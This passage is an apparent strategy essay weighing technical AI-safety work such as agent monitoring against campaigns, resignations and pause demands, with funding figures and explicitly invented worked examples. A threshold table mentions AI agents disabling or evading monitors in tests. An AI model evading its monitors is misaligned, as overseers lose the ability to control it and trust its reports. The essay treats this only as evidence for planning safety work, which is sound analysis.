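Calls for staff to resign mostly persuade people who already worry about catastrophe. Suppose 10 of a careless company's 1,000 employees are worried, and a campaign persuades five of them, and nobody else, to resign. The company loses 0.5 per cent of its staff but half the people who would have installed a monitor.

The same selection can work between companies. Critics of shaming campaigns have long argued that they do the most damage to companies that respond to shaming, which helps the others get ahead. This could well be true, but acting on it requires campaigners to know which companies are which. An early version of the argument listed OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as companies with safety in their culture. After the resignations of 2024 and the incidents of 2026, fewer people would put OpenAI on that list.

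Confrontational groups can also lose access. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, describes a possible case at Constellation, a shared workplace that houses Redwood Research and has many offices for AI company staff. As he understands it, Constellation withdrew access from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, because MIRI was too confrontational. If so, MIRI lost a place to meet people from the companies, but not access to the companies' models.

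The companies have tolerated some criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let METR's evaluators in after METR's unflattering report on the Hugging Face attack. But METR was doing technical work with OpenAI's cooperation, so its experience doesn't show that a group demanding a shutdown would get the same treatment.

Distrust of safety staff is harder to measure. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189* describes a wave of personal attacks in October 2026 on anyone associated with AI safety, and especially with effective altruism, a movement that has supported much of the field. Managers who believe the attacks may start to see an ordinary safety engineer as part of a hostile campaign. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI that month also made it look risky for employees to have outside contacts.

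### The dispute over stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, published in autumn 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander attacks a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He defines it as the view that stopping is the only ethical course, with no plan for what to do if the race continues. Under SURA, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals carry on. Its concerned employees should quit, whatever their role and however their employer compares with other companies. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do.

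Alexander sorts the alternatives into two plans, which are broader than the plans with the same letters on Greenblatt's scale. His Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. His Plan C applies if nobody achieves one. Under it, the companies that care about alignment get as far ahead as they can, pause together when they are close to superintelligence, and use up their lead on alignment research, with help from very advanced AI. They release what they hope is an aligned superintelligence just before a careless rival would overtake them.

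He prefers Plan A and wants people to keep working for it. But he thinks many of them would now sacrifice Plan C for little or no improvement in Plan A's chances. Mowshowitz replied by summarising the argument and answering each premise. The table shows the main premises, along with the beliefs that Mowshowitz thinks a supporter of SURA must hold in some combination.

| Premise | Alexander | Mowshowitz | Kind of disagreement |
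|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that help Plan A can hurt Plan C | Many do | True in general, but often false of the actions in question | Fact |
| Plan C matters because a global pause is unlikely | Yes | Yes; this is the strongest point | None |
| SURA hurts Plan C | It would wreck it | True if everyone followed SURA; a reasonable version, followed by a few more people, would probably help | Fact |
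| SURA hurts even Plan A | Yes | No, at least for a few more people | Fact |
| Alignment is almost hopeless under Plan C | A belief that would support SURA, but he is much more hopeful | Very uncertain; the pessimists have good arguments | Fact |
| Racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself | A belief that would support SURA | It seems so, though one might decide to do it anyway | Ethics |
| Racing uses up valuable time | A belief that would support SURA | Obviously true; people should discuss how much | Fact |
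| Resignations help to raise awareness | A belief that would support SURA | Obviously true; people should discuss how much | Fact |
| AI safety circles have reached a consensus for SURA | Yes | No; even a weak version is a minority view | Fact |

Most of these disagreements are about facts, and Plan C's chance of success affects the answer most. Suppose a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would give humanity a 95 per cent chance of survival. Someone who gives Plan C a 70 per cent chance of success should accept a campaign that lowers that chance by one percentage point only if it raises the chance of a pause by about 3.5 points. Someone who gives Plan C a 10 per cent chance should accept the same loss for a rise of about one point. If Mowshowitz is right that moderate pressure helps both plans, such pressure involves no trade-off between them.

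Alexander has said that a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90 per cent of the time. He derived this guess from another one, his overall estimate of a 25 per cent chance of doom, by assuming that such a well-run plan would cut that chance to a little less than half. Oliver Habryka, arguing with him, found it extremely wild to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

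The lead may also be much shorter than that. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, describes Anthropic as following a version of Plan C and expects it to end up with a lead of less than a month. CA23 does see some benefits in the strategy, since commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and the company has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. But a plan that consists of using up a lead can't achieve much with one that short. Amodei's own figure is not much better, at a few months at most.

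The evidence on the effect of resignations is mixed. *AI #189* describes a "preference cascade" in October, in which people voice concerns they had kept private once they see others doing so, and it counts David Robinson's resignation among the events that kept it going. But people can also give warnings without quitting. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Unlike such a survey, a resignation shows the public that someone who has seen the newest models would rather give up the job than go on building them.

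The ethical disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on these figures. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tests Plan C's reasoning by supposing that everyone adopts it. Every group that considers itself the good guys would then race to build the dangerous technology before the bad guys do. Buterin takes this test from Alexander's own earlier essays, which urged people to prefer methods that favour whoever is right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone. Sharma and Monalisa similarly observe in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible.

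A defender of Plan C can answer that rivals will race whatever the careful company does, so the test describes a choice nobody has. Mowshowitz rejects this as the old excuse that someone else would do the evil thing anyway. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI is not sure whether it is acceptable to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that competitors would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, a company could follow Plan C only while campaigning hard for Plan A.

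In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks the dispute leaves out the best option. A company could publicly stop its frontier training runs and resume them if nobody else follows. It would move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, so it would keep the people Plan C needs. It could also define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals.

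Irving admits that any conditional pause requires the company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are responding, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced four weeks after his essay, has some of the features he describes, including moving staff to safety work. But it covers only the pretraining of one model, and Anthropic didn't make its length depend on what other companies do.

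### Whether too many people cooperate with the companies

Alexander thinks people worried about AI have swung too far towards stopping it. Two weeks after his essay, Douglas argued that the same people are too close to the companies. Douglas distinguishes the inside game (building trust with an organisation's members and looking for compromises) from the outside game (applying external pressure). Ideally the field would combine the two, but nobody assigns people to roles, and he thinks local incentives draw too many of them towards cooperation.

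Douglas's main evidence is the spending of Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field. It once bought a seat on OpenAI's board, possibly for more than everyone was then spending on technical AI safety. He says it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, and that its chief executive left to join Anthropic. He expects new donations from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation to strengthen this pattern.

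He sees the same pull in people's careers. Junior researchers compete for mentors at leading developers, and he has heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job at one. Some worry about antagonising Anthropic even though they believe most participants in its fellowship aren't doing safety work. Anyone who hopes to work for a company has a reason to be careful about criticising it, even if it has never punished a critic.

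Douglas and Alexander could both be right, because Alexander is mostly talking about what people in AI safety circles say, and Douglas about where their money and careers go. A community can praise people who resign from AI companies while most of its members apply for jobs at the same companies.

Even so, the large share of spending that goes to cooperation doesn't prove that cooperation gets too much. It may need more money because it pays for engineers and computing power, whereas a campaign can be effective with a small staff. Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on plans that depend on companies would also justify a large share. Cooperation gets too much only if the next million dollars would do more good in a campaign. Wiblin gives some support for this when he says that public pressure on AI companies has a remarkable record for the modest effort put into it. But that record may look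 better than cooperation's partly because campaigners have every reason to publicise their victories, while successful cooperation is often confidential.

Much of Douglas's evidence about careers is also hearsay. A survey could improve on it by asking researchers whether they have kept a criticism to themselves for fear of losing a grant or a job. Funders could publish how much they give to groups that publicly oppose the companies.

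### Where the strategies support each other

The best-documented way one strategy helps the other is that people gather evidence with a company's cooperation, and outsiders then use it to demand more. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which relied on OpenAI's cooperation, shook Jacob Coxon shortly before he resigned from Anthropic. Sharma and Monalisa think his warning was harder to dismiss because researchers still at Anthropic publicly repeated parts of it. If every concerned employee had already left, nobody inside could have backed him up.

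Test results can be used in the same way. Rodriguez used outside testers' findings about Astra to explain to a general audience why companies can't slow down alone and what governments might do. OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict text, has changed over time, and *AI #197* reports that the company suggested using this measure to pace the industry. Campaigners for a limit on the rate of progress need a number to put in the rule, and often only a developer's own staff can supply it. Campaigners should still check whether a company has picked a number that makes its own progress look slow.

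Outside threats can help employees negotiate inside a company, because employees can present a concession as a way to avoid a scandal. In the clearest case, which involved a small concession, OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms for departing staff in 2024 only after journalists exposed them. There is no comparable record of employees using outside pressure to win a long delay. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 fits the pattern, but its causes remain unclear.

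Cheap techniques could also make strict rules affordable. Suppose a law required every developer to monitor all its AI agents, and one company spent 10 billion dollars a year running its agents. If monitoring added 20 per cent to that cost, the company would pay 2 billion a year to comply and would have good reason to lobby against the law. An engineer who cut the added cost to 2 per cent would reduce the bill to 200 million and weaken that reason, which would help the law's campaigners considerably.

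So far this is a prediction. The existing state laws do not delay training, and no legislators are known to have imposed a stricter AI rule because a technique had made it cheap to follow. The reverse has happened on a small scale at Google DeepMind, where the safety framework, a commitment made in advance, prompted early work on the company's misuse detectors.

Some funders are now paying for techniques that a future agreement would need. *AI #189* mentions a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for helping AI companies inspect one another. A workable inspection method would make it easier for a company to accept a limit, because the company could check that its rivals were obeying the same one.

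## How to divide effort between the two

Research on inspection methods helps both strategies, but most jobs and grants mainly help one. Choosing between the strategies means combining several uncertain estimates, and working through them in a fixed order makes it harder to forget one.

1. Estimate the chance of each level of willingness, using Shlegeris's regimes or Greenblatt's plans as the levels. The estimate should concern whichever company is likely to build the first dangerous system.
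2. Estimate how much the work would improve safety techniques, and multiply by the chance that this company adopts them.
3. Estimate how much probability the pressure would move from lower to higher willingness.
4. Subtract the harmful side effects, and whatever other people would have achieved anyway.
5. Divide each result by the effort it takes, in working months or in money.
6. Change each estimate in turn, within a believable range, and see which change reverses the answer. That estimate deserves the most checking.

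### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The tradeoff model uses the formula R = 20% × exp(−k·b), where *k* is the quality of safety techniques. Suppose a research group could raise *k* by 10 per cent, from 0.06 to 0.066.

| Willingness | Slowdown accepted (b) | Probability | Risk with k = 0.06 | Risk with k = 0.066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 0.6 | 18.8% | 18.7% |
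| Medium | 5% | 0.3 | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| High | 25% | 0.1 | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| **Expected risk** | | | **16.2%** | **15.9%** |

The better techniques lower expected risk by 0.26 percentage points. Half of this reduction comes from the medium case, although the low case is twice as likely.

A campaign achieves the same reduction if it moves 1.8 points of probability from low to high willingness, or 6.5 points from low to medium. If it takes twice as many working years as the research, it has to move twice as much probability to be equally worthwhile.

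The campaign might also drive out the safety team at a careless company, so that *b* falls from 1 to 0 in the low case. A 10 per cent chance of this reduces the campaign's benefit by 0.07 points, so the campaign would have to move 2.3 points from low to high willingness to match the research. The next table shows how other changes affect the comparison.

| Assumption | Gain from a 10% improvement in k, in points | Probability that pressure must move from low to high willingness to match it, in points |
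|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| Pressure has a 10% chance of driving out the inside team | 0.26 | 2.3 |
| The technique has only a 50% chance of adoption | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| Low willingness has a probability of 0.3 and medium 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| Cheap measures cannot remove 8 of the 20 points of risk | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| The same, but pressure can win a drastic step that removes those 8 points | 0.16 | 0.9 |

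Doubt about whether companies will adopt safety measures favours pressure. More surprisingly, if companies' willingness to slow down for safety rises from low to medium, that favours technical work. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep accepting slowdowns like those of 2026, better techniques will be worth more there than they would have been at the company with ten concerned employees.

The 8 points that cheap measures can't remove don't by themselves affect the choice between the two strategies, because they reduce the benefit of both in the same proportion. They favour pressure only if it could win something like a temporary halt to training, which in this version removes the 8 points at a slowdown of 30 per cent. Someone who thinks monitoring can't reach a large part of the risk should therefore press for that halt rather than for a slightly larger safety budget, which would leave that part in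 place.

The choice also depends on how steeply risk falls with the first small amount of slowdown. If the first 1 per cent of slowdown removed a third of the risk, losing the inside team would be far more serious. The same 10 per cent chance of driving the team out would add 0.4 points to expected risk, more than the better techniques remove in the original example.

Two people who disagree about the strategies can use the table to find out whether their disagreement comes from their views on adoption, side effects or what a campaign could win.

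### Current funding and staffing

The fourth step requires roughly knowing what other people are already doing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author guessed each organisation's numbers from staff pages and publications, and a commenter inferred from earlier upward revisions that the count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. AI company staff who work on safety only part of the time are especially easy to miss. Many of the 500 do research or run organisations and don't put pressure on anyone.

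Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed 168 million dollars to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 351 million in 2025. In September it was on track to commit more than 1 billion in 2026. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (1 November 2026), the main funders' expected giving for the year adds up to about 1.85 billion dollars. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice.

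No source shows how this money is split between cheap measures and costly tradeoffs. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, 160 million dollars, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. The funder is also giving Redwood Research more than 70 million dollars over two years. Both grants mainly pay for better techniques, although Redwood's researchers also investigate incidents, and their findings can support demands for costly changes.

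Groups that press for costly changes vary widely in size. Miller says the protest group PauseAI UK, which he organises, costs about 100,000 pounds a year to run, and when he wrote, it had secured no funding beyond June 2026. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, had fewer than 15 staff in 2025.

Election campaigns are much better funded. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that $40 million had come from Anthropic. A group so dependent on one developer may find it awkward to demand something that developer opposes.

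Opponents of stricter AI regulation also have money. Leading the Future, backed by technology executives and investors who want lighter regulation, had raised more than $140 million with its affiliates by mid-April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By late June, groups favouring safety had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and their opponents $22 million (Fortune, 2026), but neither side had achieved much. Public First Action's allies spent $13 million supporting the New York candidate Alex Bores, who lost his primary.

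### A safety researcher at a careless company

One of ten concerned employees at a company that accepts a 1 per cent slowdown needs little time for the first step, because she has seen what managers do when safety work gets in somebody's way. If she left and nobody replaced her, *b* would fall from 1 to 0.9 and risk would rise by 0.11 points, which is roughly the value of a year of her ordinary work.

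Persuading the company to accept a 2 per cent slowdown would lower risk by 1.1 points. A demand with a one in ten chance of success is therefore worth as much as her year of ordinary work. But if managers responded by closing the team, *b* would fall to 0 and risk would rise by 1.2 points.

A demand with a 20 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of ending the team lowers expected risk by 0.16 points and might take a few weeks to prepare. If the chances are 5 and 10 per cent, it raises expected risk by 0.06 points. On these figures, she should spend most of her time installing cheap safeguards and make a demand only when it is clearly more likely to succeed than to end the team.

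She can learn something about both chances by making a small request first. With support from a few capabilities researchers, she might ask for the logs of the company's strongest internal model. If managers agree grudgingly, she could probably ask for more. If they refuse even that, or have ignored the last few serious alarms, her ordinary work is worth less than 0.11 points because nobody acts on it. It then becomes more attractive to leave or to prepare one large demand with colleagues.

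### An independent technical researcher

An independent researcher has no bargaining power to lose, but he can't install safety measures himself, so the chance that a company will adopt his work matters more to him than to the employee. Redwood Research notes that the burden of a measure may depend largely on what is convenient given a company's structure, which he can't see from outside. Before he works for a year on a monitoring tool, he should find an engineer at a developer who wants to use it and ask what would stop her from using it.

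He should also ask how soon the company would build the tool without him. If the tool would be useful for two years and the company would have built its own version three months after him, he has contributed an eighth of its value. In the worked example, this cuts the gain from 0.26 points to 0.03. He will usually do better by choosing work that companies have little commercial reason to do soon, such as tests for scheming or ways to check that a rival is obeying a limit.

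It is harder to judge whether he should become a campaigner instead, because he has to compare one person's share of two collective efforts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 600 technical staff together improve *k* by 20 per cent a year. The average staff member's share of this lowers expected risk by about 0.0009 points. A campaigner needs only a 1 in 16,000 chance of moving a developer from low to high willingness to match that.

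That is harder than it sounds, because campaigners' achievements have to be divided among them too. If the 500 non-technical staff together move 5 percentage points of probability from low to high in a year, the average person's share is a 1 in 10,000 chance, somewhat better than the technical share. If they move only 3 points, the two shares are about equal. He would have to be quite confident about what the whole field of advocacy achieves before changing careers based on an average.

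His own abilities could easily matter more. Someone who is three times as productive as the average researcher and a mediocre campaigner should stay where he is unless the difference between the fields is very large. But he may underestimate how quickly he could learn to campaign. ControlAI says its only staff member in Canada had no previous policy experience and briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. A commenter on its similar work in the US sensibly asked how well its third, fourth and fifth hires would do at getting such meetings. The researcher would learn more from a few months of part-time campaigning than from further calculation.

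### A funder

A funder can support both strategies and has to decide where the next million dollars should go. A foundation might, for example, be choosing between a second research organisation the size of Resolution, for 160 million dollars, and ControlAI, which asked for 50 million a year in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026). ControlAI thinks this budget would give it about a 10 per cent chance of winning a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the next few years. Funding it for three years would cost 150 million, close to the price of the research organisation.

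Suppose the research organisation would raise *k* by 10 per cent, and a ban would have the same effect as high willingness at every developer. The ban would lower expected risk from 16.2 to 4.5 per cent. ControlAI would need a 2.2 per cent chance of success to reduce expected risk as much as the research organisation. Its own estimate of that chance could be more than four times too high, and ControlAI would still be the better choice.

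But commenters disputed that estimate, and one asked what forecasting record justified it. Another warned that telling governments about superintelligence could start an arms race, as earlier warnings had contributed to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. ControlAI replied that decisions in democracies involve many people, which should favour caution if they understand the risk. If the campaign had a 5 per cent chance of backfiring and raising risk from 16.2 to 20 per cent, ControlAI would need just under a 4 per cent chance of success. The comparison depends on these two probabilities, which nobody knows well, and on the guess that 160 million dollars buys a 10 per cent improvement in *k*.

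ControlAI estimates that its chance of success would be about 10 per cent with 50 million dollars a year and about 30 per cent with 500 million. By these figures, the extra 450 million adds less than a quarter as much per dollar as the first 50 million. The case for a first grant therefore may not justify one ten times as large.

Large foundations also run short of staff before they run short of money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact. Its hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), says that a new grantmaker would probably move more than 30 million dollars in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. One commenter doubted this because he could immediately name five organisations able to use another 10 million dollars each. The foundation replied that some wanted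 other funders, some could use the extra money only in ways that fell below its standard, and some were waiting for an investigation.

A foundation limited by staff time should compare grants by how much risk they remove per hour of investigation. This favours large grants to organisations it already knows, which are often research organisations. A small protest group might do more good per dollar and still never reach the top of the list, because investigating it takes many hours and it can spend only a little money.

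A small donor faces the opposite limit. She has little money but plenty of time to spend on each dollar, so she can support groups too small for a foundation to investigate. One thousandth of the Resolution grant would pay PauseAI UK's costs for a year. She should be wary of giving to an organisation that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded fully, because her gift would free the foundation to spend that money on its next choice. According to Douglas, the foundation has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, so a gift to one is less likely to replace its money.

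Campaign gifts have practical drawbacks. ControlAI isn't set up to receive less than $100,000 from an individual, and gifts to it are not tax deductible. Opponents can also respond to election advertising by spending more, which makes each dollar less effective. Research grants have no organised opponent, though companies may cut their own spending when someone else pays for the same work.

A funder who finds the estimates too uncertain to choose between the strategies has good reason to fund small efforts of each kind and expand those that meet a target set in advance. Splitting money evenly is harder to justify once the best opportunities in the smaller field have been funded.

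### Evidence that should change the division

People tend to read new events as support for the strategy they already prefer. Setting thresholds beforehand makes this bias harder to act on. The thresholds below are judgments, and someone with better information should adjust them before an event happens.

| Observation | Threshold | Which way to move effort |
|---|---|---|
| A developer keeps a pause while a rival launches | The pause lasts at least 30 days after the rival releases a better model, and staff or campaigners had asked for it beforehand | Towards costly tradeoffs |
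| A low-cost safeguard stops a real incident | The safeguard adds no more than 2% to computing costs, and outside reviewers confirm that it prevented serious harm | Towards cheap measures |
| Developers adopt outside research | At least two developers run the tool on their strongest internal models within six months | Towards cheap measures |
| Models defeat monitoring | In tests on a developer's real systems, agents disable or evade the monitors in more than 10% of attempts | Towards costly tradeoffs, especially limits on training and internal use |
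| A company removes safeguards | Monitoring covers less than half as much activity as a year earlier | Towards binding rules |
| Developers stop making concessions when nothing goes wrong | Twelve months pass without a serious incident, and no leading developer accepts a delay of two weeks or more | Towards cheap measures, with demands ready for the next incident |
| A regulator uses a power to stop a model | It delays one frontier model by at least 30 days, including use inside the company | Towards enforcing and extending the rule, and towards techniques that make compliance cheaper |
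| A campaign harms an inside team | At least a fifth of the team leaves within six months, cites the campaign or the company's reaction to it, and isn't replaced | Towards cheap measures and less confrontational demands |

One observation should rarely reverse a decision. A pause that meets the first threshold might have a commercial explanation, and a monitor that stops one clumsy agent may fail against a more capable one. Two or three observations that favor the same strategy would justify moving a substantial share of a budget to it. Individuals can't easily split a job between the two strategies, so they might wait for stronger evidence before changing careers, but they could start making contacts among people working on the other strategy much sooner.

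### Common errors

Announcements are easy to mistake for concessions. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that in 16 months about three UK advisers got 125 members of British legislatures to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. That is fast compared with other British campaigns, although the assessment comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI. But the signatures did not change any law. Supporters also proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not yet considered it when the assessment appeared. Over roughly the same period, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry.

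Signatures can still lead to legislation. The environmental group Friends of the Earth got 412 members of Parliament to sign a motion in its campaign for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. A funder should treat signatures as evidence that a law has become more likely, and give the campaign full credit only when a developer has to do something differently.

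Grant announcements need the same caution. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. Manifund found that by 1 November the foundation had still not published a list of the grants. If a researcher avoided a subject because the foundation seemed to have covered it, there might have been nobody working on it.

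People also tend to forget about replaceability selectively. An engineer may notice that somebody else would have attended the protest but not that somebody else would have written the monitor. How replaceable someone is also depends on the job. Coefficient Giving says in its hiring post that when a strong candidate turns it down, it often ends up with one fewer grantmaker. A large developer with a well-funded safety team can probably fill an ordinary engineering post. The best evidence of how replaceable someone would be in a job is what happened the last time someone turned it down or left.

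Treating one company as typical is also a mistake. Most of the detailed evidence from 2026 concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, because they published reports, lost outspoken staff and gave evaluators access. xAI might not use a monitor that Anthropic would install within a month, and a threat of resignations that worries OpenAI might not worry a company with few safety-minded employees. Someone who thinks a different developer will build the first dangerous system should estimate the probabilities in the first step for that developer, even if she has to guess.

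Finally, people judge strategies by how comfortable they are, which isn't evidence about risk. A researcher who does technical work can keep her friends at the companies, and one who campaigns can feel that she has no part in what they do. Expert opinion can't settle the choice either. McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 what mistakes the field had made, and found no consensus in *Big Picture AI Safety*. Some named support for the leading companies, while others named campaigning for an unhelpful pause.

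One way to check for this bias is to work out which estimates would favour the less comfortable strategy, then show the estimates to someone who practises it. If a campaigner thinks an engineer has put the chance of a successful campaign ten times too low, they can look for evidence that would settle the disagreement. If the evidence supports the engineer, she will have a better reason than habit to continue her technical work.
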